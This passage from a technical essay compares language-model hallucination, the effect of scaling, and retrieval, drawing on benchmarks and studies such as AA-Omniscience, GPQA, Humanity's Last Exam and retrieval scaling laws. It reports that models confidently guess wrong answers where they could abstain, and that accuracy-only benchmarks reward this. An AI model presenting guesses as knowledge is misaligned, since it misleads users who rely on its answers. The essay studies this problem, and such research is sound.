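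But two models cannot show that size was the reason. DeepSeek and GLM come from different companies, which chose their own training text and post-training. The models also use similar numbers of parameters for each word, 49 billion and roughly 40 billion. Shrimpton's figures include a better comparison. He estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both have between one and two trillion parameters, yet their rates were 36% and 86%. Claude Fable 5, which he describes as one of the largest models in the world, had a rate of 48%. If size caused guessing, the rates of these three models should have been much closer to DeepSeek's.

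Shrimpton also gave DeepSeek and GLM one Python task each, with contradictory requirements. DeepSeek reasoned for almost four minutes and wrote code anyway, while GLM flagged the contradiction after 12 seconds. The example shows how this kind of failure can waste time, but one answer per model is too little evidence to compare them. The task also tests whether a model detects an impossible request, which differs from testing whether it can recognize that it lacks a fact.

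His practical advice is sounder than his explanation. A buyer who chooses by size or by a general capability score may well get a model that guesses. Size has also become a less reliable guide to general capability. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point below both GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis' overall index. But a model that guesses too much may need different training, and making it smaller would remove knowledge without necessarily fixing the guessing.

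### Why training produces guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute models' guessing to both the initial training on text and the way developers score models afterwards. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its first version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), opens with a question about Kalai's birthday. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

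The argument about initial training starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this job. One checks whether the model assigns the statement a probability above a fixed threshold, and counts it as valid if so. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

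Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's output and the training text fall above the threshold. Initial training tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text. When a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones at all, it misclassifies about half the mixture, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

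A model can learn to judge the spelling of words it has rarely encountered, because spelling follows patterns, but it can only guess a birthday it has never encountered. To find out how often this happens, the researchers adapt Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday has not appeared at all. Even a model that had memorised every birthday in the text would still face these missing ones. Models also learn that a date usually follows "was born on", so they supply a date.

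For arbitrary facts of this kind, the researchers prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. With s = 20%, m = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then give a wrong birthday in at least 18% of its replies. With only 10,000 statements, the correction is larger than s and the formula sets no minimum. *Innovation* (2026) identifies a different limit in an earlier version of this result by Kalai and Vempala. That bound becomes empty when the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless one adds a further assumption about how probability is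 spread over the facts.

The formula does not include parameter count. More parameters cannot supply a birthday that the training text lacks, although more text might. Kalai and colleagues expect few scholarly references to appear only once, however, because authors repeat their publications on web pages and in later papers. They suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database does. The recall law indicates that a larger model can reduce this kind of error.

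The formula applies only to models that stay calibrated to the training text. Post-training can deliberately undo that calibration by teaching a model to write "I don't know" where the text would have given a date, so the formula doesn't make wrong answers inevitable in a finished product.

### When guessing pays

The second part of the explanation is why post-training has not solved the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so the best strategy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used benchmarks gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small. Developers who use such scores to choose among versions of a model will tend to choose the ones that guess.

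Penalties change this. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention scores 0, as in AA-Omniscience's net score. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

The expected score is above zero only when q is greater than one half, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident and otherwise abstain. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score is q − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only when q is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

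The penalty for wrong answers can also change which model is best. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by about nine points. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would score 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 and Carbon about 45, assuming that neither changed its behaviour. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.5. Someone who wants ideas to check later may reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but a wrong drug dose is harmful enough to justify a penalty far above 0.5, which favours Carbon.

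Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, to show how scoring affects the comparison between models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone favours o4-mini, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −56 and GPT-5-mini −5. When the researchers told both models always to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Much of o4-mini's apparent lead in knowledge had come from guessing more often.

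The incentive argument is plausible, but this experiment involved no training, so it cannot show that accuracy benchmarks caused the guessing. Most of the researchers did the work at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. Anthropic's models faced the same tests, yet they had the three lowest AA hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience appeared. Developers evidently have some freedom to train for abstention even when that lowers their scores elsewhere. The incentives may also be improving, since Artificial Analysis' overall index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers there.

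### Size, training or retrieval

A model does not have to be large to abstain. In June 2026 the lowest AA hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. This is less impressive than it looks, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that a small model may find it easier to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with a little knowledge has to judge whether it has enough to answer. Learning more can therefore create more doubtful cases, which could make abstention harder, though not impossible, for a larger model.

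There is much stronger evidence that abstention comes from training. TruthRL used reinforcement learning to make a model more truthful without changing its size. Google's models changed just as sharply. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an AA hallucination rate of 88% on the original questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has about 59% accuracy and a rate of 11% on the newer set. Google may also have changed the model's size, and the questions differ, but a modest difference in accuracy can hardly explain such a large drop in guessing.

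Developers can also make a finished model abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table gives the results on a scale of 100, with a penalty of 1 in the net scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
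| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

With the check, every model's accuracy fell but its net score rose, using the same parameters and no new information. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also helped, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 without the check. But when the prompt announced penalties of 3 or 9, all four models without the check still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

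AA-Omniscience cannot measure what retrieval adds, because it doesn't let models search. Retrieval can supply a missing fact so that the model needn't abstain, but the model first has to recognise that it should search. Jackson and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated model may ignore a search tool when it needs one and call it when it doesn't. They suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but are less likely to guess, may suit systems that pass difficult questions to search. Such a model still needs enough knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model that reads MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing, however good the datastore is.

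## Questions that searching does not answer: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can search for the missing fact, but some questions have answers that no page states. Suppose someone stirs plenty of silver chloride and silver bromide into one beaker of pure water until no more dissolves. How many dissolved chloride ions are there for each dissolved bromide ion? A search finds each salt's solubility in water, about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles per litre for silver chloride and 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ for silver bromide, and dividing the first by the second gives 18.

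Both figures are correct, but the answer is wrong because each figure applies to a salt on its own. In the beaker, the two salts share the dissolved silver. For each salt, the silver concentration multiplied by the concentration of the other ion equals a constant, the solubility product. The silver concentration cancels when we take the ratio of the other two ions' concentrations, leaving 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 5.4 × 10⁻¹³, or about 330. These constants are also on the web, but only someone who already realizes that the salts share the silver will look for them.

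The best evidence for scaling comes from questions whose answers have to be worked out. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam consist largely of questions chosen to be hard to answer by searching.

### GPQA

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) called their benchmark "Google-proof" in its title. It has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access answered only 34% correctly, compared with 65% for experts with PhDs, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

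Artificial Analysis gives these figures for the 198-question Diamond subset, but they almost certainly describe the full set. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* that Diamond contains the questions that most experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The gap between the two groups should therefore be wider on Diamond than on the full set.

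The best models now answer almost all of the Diamond questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, is two questions behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its overall index in September because it no longer separated the best models.

### What retrieval adds

Lyu and colleagues tested whether retrieval could help with such questions. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the datastores were too narrow, often just Wikipedia. Their datastore, CompactDS, holds 380 billion words of filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics, code and forum posts, split into 256-word passages. A fast approximate search picks candidates from 1.9 billion passages, and a slower exact search with a stronger embedding model ranks them. In the results below,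 each model received the ten top-ranked passages.

| Model | GPQA physics | GPQA biology | GPQA chemistry | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 26.7% | 47.4% | 25.7% | 46.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CompactDS | 29.4% | 47.4% | 29.0% | 55.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 64.2% | 78.2% | 50.8% | 72.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with CompactDS | 62.0% | 73.1% | 45.4% | 77.0% | 65.4% |

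On MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic and professional subjects, retrieval raised the small model's score most of the way to the large model's. On GPQA, it hardly helped the small model and lowered the large model's score in all three sciences, from about 61% to 57% overall. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports consistent improvements on every benchmark and at every model size. Without retrieval, the large model scored about twice as high on GPQA as the small one, but it is also a newer version with different training, so size may not explain the whole difference.

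One likely reason for the poor GPQA result is that the system uses the question itself as the search query. For the beaker problem, this would return pages about silver salts, which contain the misleading figures. A model that could have solved the problem without searching may then rely on those figures.

MATH provides better evidence for retrieval. Its problems rarely have answers that can be looked up, and the researchers had removed passages that closely matched the test questions. Retrieval still improved both models' scores, by 9 and 5 points, probably because a passage can supply a theorem or a worked solution to a similar problem. Teaching materials seem to help with GPQA as well. When Lyu and colleagues replaced CompactDS with Google and kept only the PDFs, the small model's GPQA score rose from 29.9% to 34.6%. PDFs on the web include many lecture notes and solutions to problem sets.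 A model can look up a method and then apply it, so finding an answer and working it out are less separate than the beaker problem suggests.

QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, also gained from retrieval. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 58.1% to 63.1%, or ten more correct answers, whether the passages came from Google or CompactDS. In an earlier study, the same model reached 63.6% with Search-o1, a system that searches repeatedly while it reasons. These gains are small compared with the improvement since then, from QwQ's 58% to more than 96%.

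Better selection of passages might add more. Lyu and colleagues estimated an upper limit by choosing, from 100 retrieved passages, the three that most increased the small model's probability of giving the correct answer. With these passages, the small model scored 63.1% on MMLU-Pro and beat the larger model working alone. No real system could choose passages this way, because it requires knowing the answer. The procedure also favours passages that push the model towards the right option by accident.

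### Humanity's Last Exam

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models already scored above 90% on popular tests, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions were too hard for the leading models of the time and went to expert reviewers. The final public set has 2,500 questions, of which 24% are multiple-choice and the rest need a short exact answer.

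The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. They ran models with and without search, flagged the questions that only a model with search got right, and checked each one by hand.

HLE therefore cannot show how often search helps with expert questions in general, because its filter removed many of the questions where search helped. It can show how well models answer questions that an easy search does not resolve. Even this is now less certain, because the filter relied on search models from early 2025, and a current agent that searches for an hour may find answers they missed.

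At first, every model scored below 10% on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The best score on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam was 25.3% in August 2025 and had risen to 54.8% by late 2026. These are scores without tools. Scores with tools are harder to interpret because the tools may include both web search and code execution. Code can carry out a long calculation without retrieving anything, so a higher score with tools does not necessarily come from retrieval. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* also warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam and articles about it, so a model with web access might find the answer key.

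### Knowledge and reasoning in HLE-Diamond

A newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 revised questions, half of them testing mainly reasoning and half mainly knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives these scores for the two leading models in October:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

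The models tie on reasoning questions, so they differ only on knowledge questions. Both also lose far more points on knowledge than on reasoning, and about two thirds of Opus 5.5's wrong answers are to knowledge questions. This weakens the case for using HLE to dismiss retrieval, since a datastore can supply missing knowledge. It is unclear how much a datastore would help here, because the organisers had already removed easily searchable questions from the original exam. A direct test would be to give the same models a search tool, without code, on the 500 knowledge questions.

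Recall alone does not produce a high score either. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest closed-book accuracy on AA-Omniscience, scored 60% on HLE-Diamond, eight points below Opus 5.5.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 models' answers to questions from the original exam and found that a single general factor dominated. Subject labels such as chemistry or history explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns. The researchers call the general factor a reasoning factor, but the analysis shows only that models which do well on some questions tend to do well on others, and greater knowledge could produce the same pattern. They did not test whether the questions divide into knowledge and reasoning, so the result does not rule out that division.

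Some HLE questions and answers are faulty, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that nobody had systematically measured how this affected comparisons on the benchmark. Some of the difference between the best scores on the old and new versions may come from the corrections.

### Is this progress scaling?

Models have clearly become much better at questions that searching does not answer. It is harder to tell whether increased size is the reason, because developers usually change several things at once.

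Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training and before reinforcement learning, helps to separate the causes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan objects to using loss alone as a limit on AI development, partly because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists examples together with scores on a general capability index.

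| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, so more or better initial training cannot easily explain why o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and o3 took the same approach further. Better initial training also helped, since GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, but GPT-4.5 is still well behind o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also predict text nearly equally well, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

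o1 had both reinforcement learning and extra reasoning at answer time, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Artificial Analysis' tests of one model at different effort settings isolate the effect of the extra reasoning. With the same parameters and training, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the company's overall index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Much of that index consists of long practical tasks, so the effect on exam questions may differ. Training still matters, because a model has to learn to use the extra time well.

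The timing fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's own index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup began around April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. This is only a correlation, and companies were also spending more on computing in those years.

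Kaplan gives better evidence on compute, at least for one company. Most recent gains in capability have come from better ways to train and run models. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and some of these advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover those better methods.

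Training compute alone doesn't determine a model's size, however. A common rule of thumb is that initial training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 20 trillion tokens, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a model with 10²⁶ / (6 × 2 × 10¹³), or about 830 billion, parameters. A mixture-of-experts model could have several times more, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

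Algorithms and compute also don't always contribute separately. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The difference can be credited to the design or to the larger run, and the choice is partly a matter of convention.

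Reinforcement learning takes training compute, so part of this progress counts as scaling in the broad sense. The evidence that adding parameters helped is much weaker. Defenders of scaling are right that better models now solve problems that people did not solve by searching, but the clearest gains came from changing how models were trained and letting them reason for longer.

### How far exam scores carry over to technical work

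Leaked questions could explain some of the improvement. GPQA and HLE are public, so their questions may have entered later models' training data. HLE's makers keep a private set to detect this, but Scale Labs publishes no scores on it. Leaked questions can also inflate results with retrieval. In Lyu and colleagues' test with Google, the small model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 39.8% to 46.4%. It fell to 42.8% when the researchers removed every paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, so more than half the gain depended on those paragraphs.

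Leakage probably does not explain all the progress, because models also do well on research-level physics problems with private answers. The hard part of CritPt v2 contains 40 such problems and excludes 30 others that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solves 72% of the 40 when it can run Python but has no internet connection. Unlike most scores with tools, this one therefore measures performance with code but without search.

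A larger difficulty is that exam writers have already chosen the relevant facts, removed ambiguities and made sure that one answer is correct. An engineer who asks about a pressure vessel may leave out the alloy, and the answer may depend on a safety standard that changed last year. The calculation resembles a GPQA question, but the model first has to get the alloy from the engineer and find the current standard. If it uses an outdated limit, the answer can be wrong even when the calculation is done correctly.

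Models taking HLE also state their confidence in each answer, and Scale Labs measures how far that confidence differs from their accuracy, which is called calibration error. Two models on its leaderboard answered 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 percentage points. The first would be much safer to use, because its stated confidence better indicates which answers need checking.

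*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency by giving 18 models 544 simple tasks in groups of four related prompts. The five best models succeeded on 96–98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. Most of that drop is expected, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tasks has an 89% chance of completing them all. Most errors involved images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

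## Trading training data for retrieval: a controlled experiment

Commercial models differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether a given body of text is more useful in the training data or in a datastore. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* by training their own models of up to 3 billion parameters and varying one quantity at a time. Most earlier studies had compared a small model that could search with a much larger one without search.

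### Small models with retrieval against larger ones, 2021–2024

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. RETRO divides a text into pieces of 64 tokens. For each piece, it finds similar pieces in a database of almost 2 trillion tokens, and uses them and the text that followed them to predict what comes next. It predicted text better than Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, on most parts of a standard test collection. Some of this advantage came from copying, because parts of the test texts were also in the database. But RETRO also beat an ordinary model of similar size on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited months after the researchers collected the data. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, a fine-tuned RETRO answered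 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a closed-book model of similar size.

A year later, *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) compared models with an even larger difference in size. Its 11-billion-parameter model with retrieval answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, answered 39.6%. The comparison somewhat favoured Atlas, because the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 examples, whereas PaLM had examples only in its prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Atlas scored 47.9%, well behind the 67.5% of Chinchilla, a closed-book model with 70 billion parameters.

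In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar split. Their datastore, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. Using less than a tenth of it, Llama 2 7B beat Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B, neither of which used retrieval, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. With the full datastore, its TriviaQA score rose from 64.1% to 77.0%, but its MMLU score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%. Even with retrieval, the 7B model did not beat the 13B model on MMLU or medical exam questions.

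PaLM and Llama 2 are far weaker than the models of 2026, so Atlas's win over a model fifty times its size does not show that a small model with search would beat a current large one. The poor exam results are also dated, because they depended partly on the quality of the retrieval.

### Searching the training data again

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models on web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, then let each model search the same collection while answering questions. The last column of the table shows how many times more training compute a model without retrieval would need to reach the same MMLU score.

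| Parameters | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

Each model with retrieval beat the next larger one without it, although the first did so by less than half a point. Retrieval also gave the smaller models some text they had not trained on, but this was not the main reason for the gain, because searching only about as much text as the model had trained on worked nearly as well on MMLU. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions also made little difference. The models had evidently failed to learn much of their training text, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model needs many repetitions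 to store a fact.

The benefit was far greater for rare facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly on its own and 74.0% with retrieval. Over 70% of the answers are on Wikipedia, but the model scored only 55.4% with a widely used copy of Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues made a newer copy that kept more of the tables and information boxes, which raised the score to 69.0%. Adding the other web pages that the question writers had used as sources raised it to 85.2%. The model was the same throughout, so these differences came entirely from the datastore.

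### How the experiment works

Singh and colleagues trained models of six sizes from scratch: 30 million, 136 million, 233 million, 728 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. All use the design of OLMo 2, an open model family. The training data came from DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages, and ranged up to 100 billion tokens.

The datastores also came from DCLM and held up to 20 billion tokens. In the main condition, they contained only text the models had not trained on. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the next larger one, so the researchers could vary the amount of text without otherwise changing the selection. In a second condition, the datastore contained text from the model's training data.

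For each question, the researchers used an embedding model to find five passages and placed them before the question. The nine benchmarks cover common sense, science and general facts. Six are multiple-choice tests for which the researchers could also analyse accuracy.

The main measure of loss is the perplexity of the correct answer per character. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, and the answer has n characters, then

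L = p^(−1/n)

A loss of 1 means the model is certain of the correct answer. A loss of 2 means it is, on average, as uncertain about each character as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The loss can fall even when the model still gives the wrong answer.

### The two equations

Without retrieval, the researchers describe the loss as

L(N, D) = A (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

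N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B set how much loss more parameters and more data can remove, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly that loss falls. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The researchers fitted these constants separately for each benchmark.

With retrieval, they subtract a further term:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × ln(1 + ηR/10⁹)

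P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval and has the same form as the first equation, and R is the number of tokens in the datastore. C sets the size of the gain, and η determines how soon it appears as the datastore grows. Larger models gain less from retrieval if δ is positive, as do models with more training data per parameter if ζ is positive. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks and negative on the other two, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA.

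For SimpleQA, the fitted values are C = 0.01007, δ = 0.814, ζ = 0.388 and η = 10⁶. Take a model with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion training tokens and a datastore of 1 billion tokens. It has 20 training tokens per parameter, so the second bracket is 20/10 = 2, and retrieval lowers the loss by

0.01007 × 1^(−0.814) × 2^(−0.388) × ln(1 + 10⁶) = 0.01007 × 1 × 0.764 × 13.82 ≈ 0.106

Now triple all three quantities, to 3 billion parameters, 60 billion training tokens and 3 billion datastore tokens. The gain becomes

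0.01007 × 3^(−0.814) × 2^(−0.388) × ln(1 + 3 × 10⁶) = 0.01007 × 0.409 × 0.764 × 14.91 ≈ 0.047

The gain falls by more than half, because tripling the parameters cuts it by 59% while tripling the datastore raises it by only 8%. The number of training tokens per parameter stays at 20.

A reduction of 0.106 is small in practice. Suppose it lowers the loss on a ten-character answer from 2.5 to 2.394. The probability of that exact answer then rises by more than 50%, from about 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 6,200, but the model will still almost never give it. The share of exactly correct answers on SimpleQA likewise hardly varied across the experiment, and the researchers could not fit a stable law to it.

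The formula is also too imprecise for the third decimal place to be meaningful. When Singh and colleagues left whole retrieval curves out of the SimpleQA fit and then predicted them, the average error was 10% of the loss. Since the fitted floor L₀ is 1.72, this error is typically larger than the gain of 0.106. Errors in the two terms may partly cancel when one compares the same model with and without retrieval, so the formula is more useful for showing how the gain changes than for predicting a model's score.

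### How large the datastore has to be

Most of the benefit came from fairly small datastores. With one datastore token per parameter, for example 1 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, the models reached a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. Datastores up to twenty times larger added little.

This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues, who found that accuracy on factual questions kept improving as the datastore grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. One likely reason is that the two studies measured different benefits. Even a fairly small random sample of web pages can include something on a question's general topic, which can make the right answer more probable without stating it. Singh and colleagues read some of the retrieved passages and found that they often matched the topic but lacked the name or date in question. Finding the exact fact may take a much larger datastore,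 or a better chosen one, such as the complete Wikipedia that Fang and colleagues used.

The data also do not show what happens beyond 20 billion tokens. The logarithm in the second equation rises without limit, but a curve that levels off fitted almost equally well. For small datastores, the fitted value of η implies that 1 million tokens, roughly ten novels, would provide half the benefit of 1 billion, which is hard to believe for SimpleQA's obscure facts. η had reached the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, so the experiment does not show where the benefit begins.

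New information accounted for only a small part of retrieval's benefit. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving only from their own training data gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest for models with little training and nearly disappeared as training increased. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' results and strengthens the case for retrieval, because looking up a document can help even when the model was trained on it.

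However, the unseen text came from the same web collection and was not necessarily more recent. For facts that have changed since training, new text could account for a much larger share of the benefit.

### When retrieval replaces training data

To compare the two uses of text, the researchers asked how much training data the same model would need to reach the same loss without retrieval. If D_eff is that amount, each datastore token replaces

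σ = (D_eff − D) / R

training tokens. In the overall trend, retrieval became an efficient replacement at about five training tokens per parameter, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 6.4. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that is 5 billion tokens of training data. This is a low threshold. Even the five models that Fang and colleagues trained had about 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3.1 8B had far more.

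On Natural Questions, a datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens when the model had one training token per parameter, 2.7 when it had ten, and 13.6 when it had 100. The ratio rises mainly because each additional training token helps less. It can therefore be high even when retrieval helps only slightly, and the gain per datastore token was much smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model than for the smallest one. On CommonsenseQA, the ratios ranged from several hundred to almost 2,000. More training data barely lowers the loss on that benchmark, so matching even a small gain from retrieval would take an enormous amount of training data.

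Counting tokens also leaves out the computation used by the retriever. Singh and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any of the language models they trained. Processing a datastore token takes about 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations, while training a 1-billion-parameter model on a token takes about 6 billion. At this size, a datastore token has to replace about 2.7 training tokens to offset the computation spent processing it. It replaced roughly that many on Natural Questions at ten tokens per parameter. For the 30-million-parameter model, embedding the largest datastore took almost 12 times as much computation as the longest training run.

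Retrieval need not have this disadvantage. Several models can share a datastore, and Shao and colleagues used a retriever with only 177 million parameters. But the model also needs extra compute to read the retrieved passages for every question. For the 1-billion-parameter model, retrieval would use as much compute as the longest training run after about 50 million questions, so a busy service might do better to use more compute for training.

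### Why probability and accuracy favour different models

Small models gained more in the probability they gave the right answer, but larger models gained more in accuracy. This can happen because accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options.

Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 3%. Reading a passage on the topic raises these to 4% and 9%, so the right option is four times as probable as before, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model might start with 20% for the right option and 22% for the wrong one, and move to 26% and 20% after reading the passage. It now chooses correctly, although its probability for the right option rose by less than a third.

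These numbers are invented, but the experiment supports the explanation. Singh and colleagues repeated their analysis with a score that compares the probability of the right option with those of the others. On five of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, this score followed the same pattern as accuracy. The reversal therefore appears once the score takes the wrong options into account, even if the model doesn't have to choose an option.

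The experiment does not establish why larger models separate the options better. They may be better at identifying which option a passage supports, while a smaller model mainly recognizes the topic and assigns higher probability to all the related options. They may also start closer to the right choice, so that a small improvement from retrieval is enough. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that Pythia models, which had limited training, stayed near chance on MMLU up to 12 billion parameters even with retrieval, while the better-trained OLMo models benefited from it.

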